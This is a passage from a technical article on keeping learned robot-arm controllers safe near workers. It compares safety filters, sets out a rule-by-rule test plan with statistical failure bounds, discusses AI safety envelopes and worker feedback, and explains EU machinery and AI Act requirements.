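| Taking a block from a hand | 0.014 J clamped, 0.265 J free | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same with SmolVLA | 0.014 J clamped, 0.265 J free | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth | 0.001 J | 63% | 63% | 85% |

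There were no violations with PACS. A violation in the last column means that the arm could have touched the person with too much energy, whether or not it did. The measured runs with the fork used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

Römer and colleagues also compared PACS with a control barrier function on the sorting task. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS and 43% with the barrier function, which often pushed the arm into unfamiliar positions. Each method had 30 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though a barrier function with different settings might have done better. Successful runs were also slightly faster with PACS, averaging 32.6 s against 35.8 s.

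In the simulation by Parma and colleagues, by contrast, an arm that could steer around a person got far more done than one that could only slow down. That arm followed a fixed task and could return to its path after a detour, whereas the diffusion policy had to choose its next action from wherever the filter had pushed it. Braking along the path is probably better for a policy that imitates demonstrations, unless people often stand in the way for a long time. A planner or a policy trained with detours can make better use of steering.

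A filter that replaces the whole action can also interfere with the robot's task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested this with a learned policy that always lifted and spilled a bag. A filter that switched to a safe action whenever the policy's action was unsafe kept the bag from rising much but hardly let the arm move it. A barrier function learned from images removed only the unsafe part of each action, and the arm slid the bag along the table.

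*Safety-Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning Control for Human-Robot Collaboration in Construction* (2024) combines a neural network with a *reference governor*, which adjusts the target before the arm's lower-level controller follows it. The governor limits torque, joint angle, speed and distance. The paper reports a collision rate of 0% in static and dynamic construction scenarios.

Agarwal's filter shows how far a barrier function can fall short of its theory in practice. It protected objects, not people, from an arm controlled by a large vision-language-action model. In simulation, with stationary and moving hazards, it cut the share of runs with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share that finished the task without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. On a small real arm, it cut contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 runs to 3.

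More than a quarter of the simulated runs still ended in a collision because the guarantee holds only if the hazard is fixed, the measurements are exact and some action satisfies every inequality. The software estimated the hazard's shape from camera images and updated its position every fifth step (about every 0.25 s). The hazards moved at only 5 cm/s, so they covered about 1 cm between updates, whereas a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 40 cm.

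When no action satisfies the inequalities, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original action, which is the wrong default near a person. In the example cell, an integrator could use a barrier function to adjust the policy's actions and the Munich shield to check the result. The barrier function would keep the arm moving where there is room, and if it found no permitted action, the arm would carry out the last stop the shield had verified.

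## Testing each rule in its own context, and what standards and law require

The Munich shield protects people only while the tracker, the brakes and the context variables work as the integrator assumed, so somebody has to test the finished cell. It is better to plan the test runs rule by rule than to let the cell run for a week, because nobody will be near the arm for most of that week and the rules for rare contexts will hardly ever apply.

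### Six kinds of run for each rule

One rule in the example cell covers the handover of a blunt part. "Handover in progress" becomes true when the worker presses a foot switch and reaches for the part. The arm may then touch her hand, but may not move faster than 0.49 m/s. This permission ends when her hand is more than 70 cm from the gripper. The separation rule protects the colleague throughout.

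| Kind of run | What happens | The cell passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Condition true | The worker takes parts at different speeds and from different sides | The arm stays within 0.49 m/s and she gets the part |
| Condition false | The colleague puts her hand where the worker's usually is | The arm stops before it can touch her |
| Condition becomes true | The worker asks for a part while the arm is moving at 1.0 m/s | The arm has slowed to 0.49 m/s before the software permits contact |
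| Condition becomes false | The worker lets go and walks away | The permission ends once the gap exceeds 70 cm |
| Sensor fault | The tester covers the camera, delays its images or freezes them | The arm stops |
| Two rules at once | The colleague walks up while the worker is taking the part | The arm obeys the stricter limit |

A frozen image is probably the hardest of these faults to detect, because distances keep arriving and look valid. Each change of condition needs many runs, since it can come at any point in the arm's movement. Six rules also form 15 pairs, although the rules in some pairs can never apply together.

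The tester should not use a real person's hand when a failure could hurt that person. The tester can mount a dummy hand with a force gauge on a motorised rail, move it at up to 2.0 m/s, and replace the knife with a blunt copy. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) describes a search run on a mobile robot, and a similar search can suggest further difficult runs. The tester should leave those runs out of the violation rate because the search is designed to pick bad cases.

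### What to record

For each context, the tester should record:

- violations, with the duration and the largest excess over the limit;
- interventions by the safety filter;
- wrong context labels, with missed and false ones counted separately;
- the time between a change in the cell and the change of limit;
- the share of tasks the arm completed.

To find the wrong labels, the tester can compare the cell's log with video from a separate camera that somebody labels afterwards.

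The table gives invented results for three contexts.

| Context | Runs | Violations | Runs with an intervention | Missed contexts | Slowest switch | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover of a part | 300 | 0 | 12 | 9 | 0.10 s | 288 |
| Colleague passing, part in gripper | 300 | 0 | 171 | 2 | 0.30 s | 300 |
| Handover of the knife | 300 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 s | 96 |

No context had a violation, but only the first row is reassuring. When the colleague passed, the filter had to intervene in 57% of the runs, so the policy has not learned to slow down by itself. The software failed to detect her twice, which didn't matter only because she was too far away. The separation distance of 1.09 m assumed a reaction time of 0.1 s, but the slowest switch took 0.30 s, which would require a distance of 1.61 m. In the last row, the arm completed only 96 of 300 knife handovers, which suggests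 that it avoids them.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If the arm breaks a rule with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs without a violation, the bound is about 1%. But if these were ordinary deliveries and only 2% of them included a handover, the handover rule applied in about six runs, and its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. An arm that broke the rule in 39% of handovers would still have a 5% chance of completing all six without a violation.

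| Handovers without a violation | Upper bound for the handover rule | Ordinary deliveries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,500 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 3,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 15,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 150,000 |

A tester who stages the handovers needs only the number in the first column.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the number of runs in advance. A plan that allows one violation needs 473 runs for the same 1% bound. If the integrator changes the cell after a violation, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

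Testing several rules takes more runs per rule than testing one. With six separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 26% if the tests are independent. To be 95% confident that all six 1% bounds hold, the tester needs 477 clean runs per rule.

Runs with the same person are not fully independent either. Suppose ten people do 30 handovers each, and the correlation between two runs by the same person is 0.1. The 300 runs then count as about 77 independent ones by a common rule of thumb, and the bound rises to 3.8%. Adding people would lower the bound more than adding runs per person.

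A 1% bound on the failure rate per handover still allows up to four failures per shift, on average, for a worker who takes 400 parts. Test runs can expose a bad policy, but the argument that the cell is safe has to rest mainly on how its safeguards are built.

### Safeguards against the weaknesses of a learned controller

*Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* (Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing such safeguards and applies it to a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

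Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a process that follows ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard. The team started with a list of generic AI risk factors, which can arise at any stage of development. They analysed how each factor affected their system and drew up a final list. For each factor on that list, they defined a measure that reduces the risk while the robot is running.

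The institute calls the three types of measures self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking. Together they form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the learned function. In the example cell, these measures might reject a hand position that jumps half a metre between two images, or stop the arm when the policy's inputs lie outside the range of its training data.

The team tested the envelope in 10,000 simulated scenarios in which an arm moved a workpiece to a goal while a worker entered the workspace in different ways. Each measure raised the share of scenarios that ended safely, and combining them raised it further, which suggests the measures address different weaknesses. The envelope also stopped some runs that the controller could have completed safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

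The institute's account gives no percentages, so readers cannot judge the size of either effect. An assessor would also want separate results for each way of entering the workspace. If one of them made up 1% of the scenarios, even a record of no failures would only show that its failure rate was below about 3%.

The method is still a useful addition to an ordinary risk assessment, which starts from sources of harm such as a blade. With a list of AI risk factors, the assessor can start from the ways a learned function can go wrong and ask in which contexts each would hurt someone.

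### Testing whether people feel safe

A robot arm can stay within every limit and still frighten the person beside it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) examined how well people's ratings reflect this fear. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the robot's behaviour, and software turns their judgements into a reward.

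The review covered 20 studies, selected from 199 records published between 2020 and 2025. Many of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. Satisfaction was the most common psychological measure, while only one study measured perceived safety and only one measured trust. Researchers have therefore rarely measured whether people feel safe with the robots they are training.

In their virtual reality experiment, participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot delivered and collected them. The robot stopped whenever it came within 1 m of a person or another robot. Participants pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether it had kept enough distance. One group could do this whenever they liked. The software asked the other group for a rating after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt.

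Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of the 48 people who finished because they had given no feedback. That left 23 who chose when to give feedback and 21 whom the software prompted. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires about perceived safety, mental workload and sense of control.

Coroiu and colleagues measured physical safety by the inverse of the time to collision. A robot 2 m away and closing at 0.5 m/s would arrive in 4 s, which gives 0.25 per second. At 1 m and the same speed, the value doubles to 0.5. They took the highest value in the five seconds before each piece of feedback.

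| Measure | Participant chose the moment | Software asked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Positive answers | 78% | 93% |

The prompted group answered more often, but their answers matched the safety questionnaire less well. The groups differed by 1.0 on the statistical model's scale in how closely feedback tracked perceived safety (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). The difference for physical threat to the person was weaker, at 0.16, and its interval just included zero (−0.01 to 0.35).

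Coroiu and colleagues conclude that prompting yields more data without extra effort, because workload did not differ credibly between the groups. But the interval for that difference ran from −0.78 to 0.48, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. They also note that many answers may have been positive because the prompt appeared just as a task was finished, and because the question asked only whether the distance was "sufficient", which the 1 m stop technically always ensured.

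The participants came from the research institute's own staff, and no robot learned from their feedback. The experiment therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that people report discomfort better when they can do so at once. The example cell could have a button for the worker to press whenever the arm bothers her, and the log could store the context at that moment. The questionnaire is still necessary, because a worker who never presses the button may also be uneasy. Her feedback should only ever tighten a limit, because getting used to a fast arm and rating it highly doesn't make her hand any harder to injure.

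### Voluntary standards

ISO 10218:2025 is voluntary in the European Union, as standards generally are. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the new Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows a harmonised standard listed in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. A manufacturer may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

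Coroiu and colleagues summarise Part 2 of ISO 10218 as setting safety requirements according to how the person and the robot interact. That leaves room for context-dependent rules, provided the functions enforcing them are reliable enough.

Functional-safety standards define how reliable a safety function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard usually used for machine controls, grades safety functions from level a to level e. Level d, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set as the default for robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The integrator should take the level for each function from the 2025 edition.

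Nobody can demonstrate level d by running the cell, because that would take about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate of dangerous failures from the failure rates of the components, add a second channel so that a single fault does not disable the function, and control how programmers specify, write and check the software. A neural network fits this approach poorly, because it can give a wrong answer even when all the hardware works correctly, and nobody wrote a specification for its weights.

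ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 covers AI in functional safety, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. Fraunhofer IKS based its envelope on the report's approach of surrounding the AI function with other safeguards. The institute also writes that AI functions cannot currently provide the reliability guarantees that safe operation needs. For now, it seems wise to leave the safety function to conventional software and let the network choose only among the actions the software permits.

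Keeping learned components out of the safety function is difficult. In the example cell, the policy can sit outside it, but a neural network that recognises handovers cannot, because the filter depends on the network's output. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. By that definition, any recogniser that can relax a limit probably performs part of a safety function. Using a safety-rated foot switch to signal handovers instead would avoid the problem.

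### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Machines lawfully placed on the market under the directive before that date may stay on sale.

The EU machinery regulation does not prohibit learned safety functions. Its list of higher-risk products includes safety components that rely on machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. Third-party assessment is compulsory for this category, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The manufacturer can have an outside body examine the type, approve the whole quality system or verify a single unit. Verifying a single unit would suit a cell that an integrator builds only once. For a machine with an embedded learned system, the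 procedure covers only that system.

A second list includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. Manufacturers may assess these products themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, an outside body must assess these products too.

The requirements themselves are in Annex III, and several of them translate directly into tests.

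| Section | Requirement | Test in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2 | Users can test the safety functions, with the equipment and procedures they need | A technician repeats the runs with the supplied dummy hand |
| 1.2.1 | Neither the machine nor an operator can change safety settings in a hazardous way, even while the machine is learning | The tester tries to raise the handover limit from the policy and from the control panel |
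| 1.2.6 | A power or network failure causes no hazard, and the machine does not drop what it holds | The tester cuts the power while the gripper holds the knife |
| 1.3.7 | Protection against dangerous contact and psychological stress suits the way people and machine work together | The tester measures contact forces and gives workers a questionnaire |
| 1.4.3 | If part of a protective device fails, the moving parts stop | The tester unplugs the distance sensor while the arm is moving |

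Section 1.2.1 also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. A fixed table of limits, one for each context, seems compatible with this requirement. A layer like LILAC+, which calculates new limits while it runs, would be harder to justify unless the risk assessment had set bounds that the new limits could not exceed.

The same section requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space and to let people correct them at any time. They must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software, and the data must remain available for one year. The log of safety-software versions must cover five years. The records from the test plan would serve as a model for this log, since an authority investigating an accident would want to see which context the software had assumed.

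Retraining may also count as a "substantial modification", which gives the company that makes it the duties of a manufacturer for the affected part. The original manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create or increase a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. Retraining a policy behind an unchanged filter would not normally meet this definition, but retraining the recogniser might if it led to mistakes that required another safeguard.

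### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Only a few articles of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. They cover, among other things, classification and tests under real-world conditions. The act would have placed more of its own requirements on this AI, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to another part of the act's list of product laws.

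The Council of the EU (2026) gives overlap between the two laws as the reason and says the level of protection should stay consistent with the AI Act. The European Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards or common specifications on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those under the AI Act.

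*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that the harmonised standards on AI for machinery are not yet available. Manufacturers must still meet the existing health and safety requirements. What the Commission writes will determine how much protection the new arrangement gives.

### Questions the law leaves open

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) points out on its industry blog that the term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also the far more common networks that stopped learning before delivery.

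The text partly supports each reading. The risk assessment must include hazards that arise over the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a network with frozen weights does not evolve. But uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology is one ground for putting a product on the higher-risk list, and that uncertainty is just as great for a frozen network that recognises handovers.

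The answer also affects whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the law also requires a third-party assessment of the product. If a frozen recogniser falls outside the higher-risk list and its manufacturer can assess it internally, the Act's requirements due by 2028 may not cover it either.

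It is also unclear whether the policy itself is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, an AI system used solely to optimise performance is not one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A faulty policy could drive the arm into someone's hand, but a working filter would stop the arm first. The wording does not settle whether an assessor may take the filter into account.

An integrator planning a cell for 2027 should ask an assessment body these questions before choosing the sensors. If the answers are uncertain, using the foot switch for handovers and a conventional safety-rated sensor for separation would keep learned components out of the safety functions.
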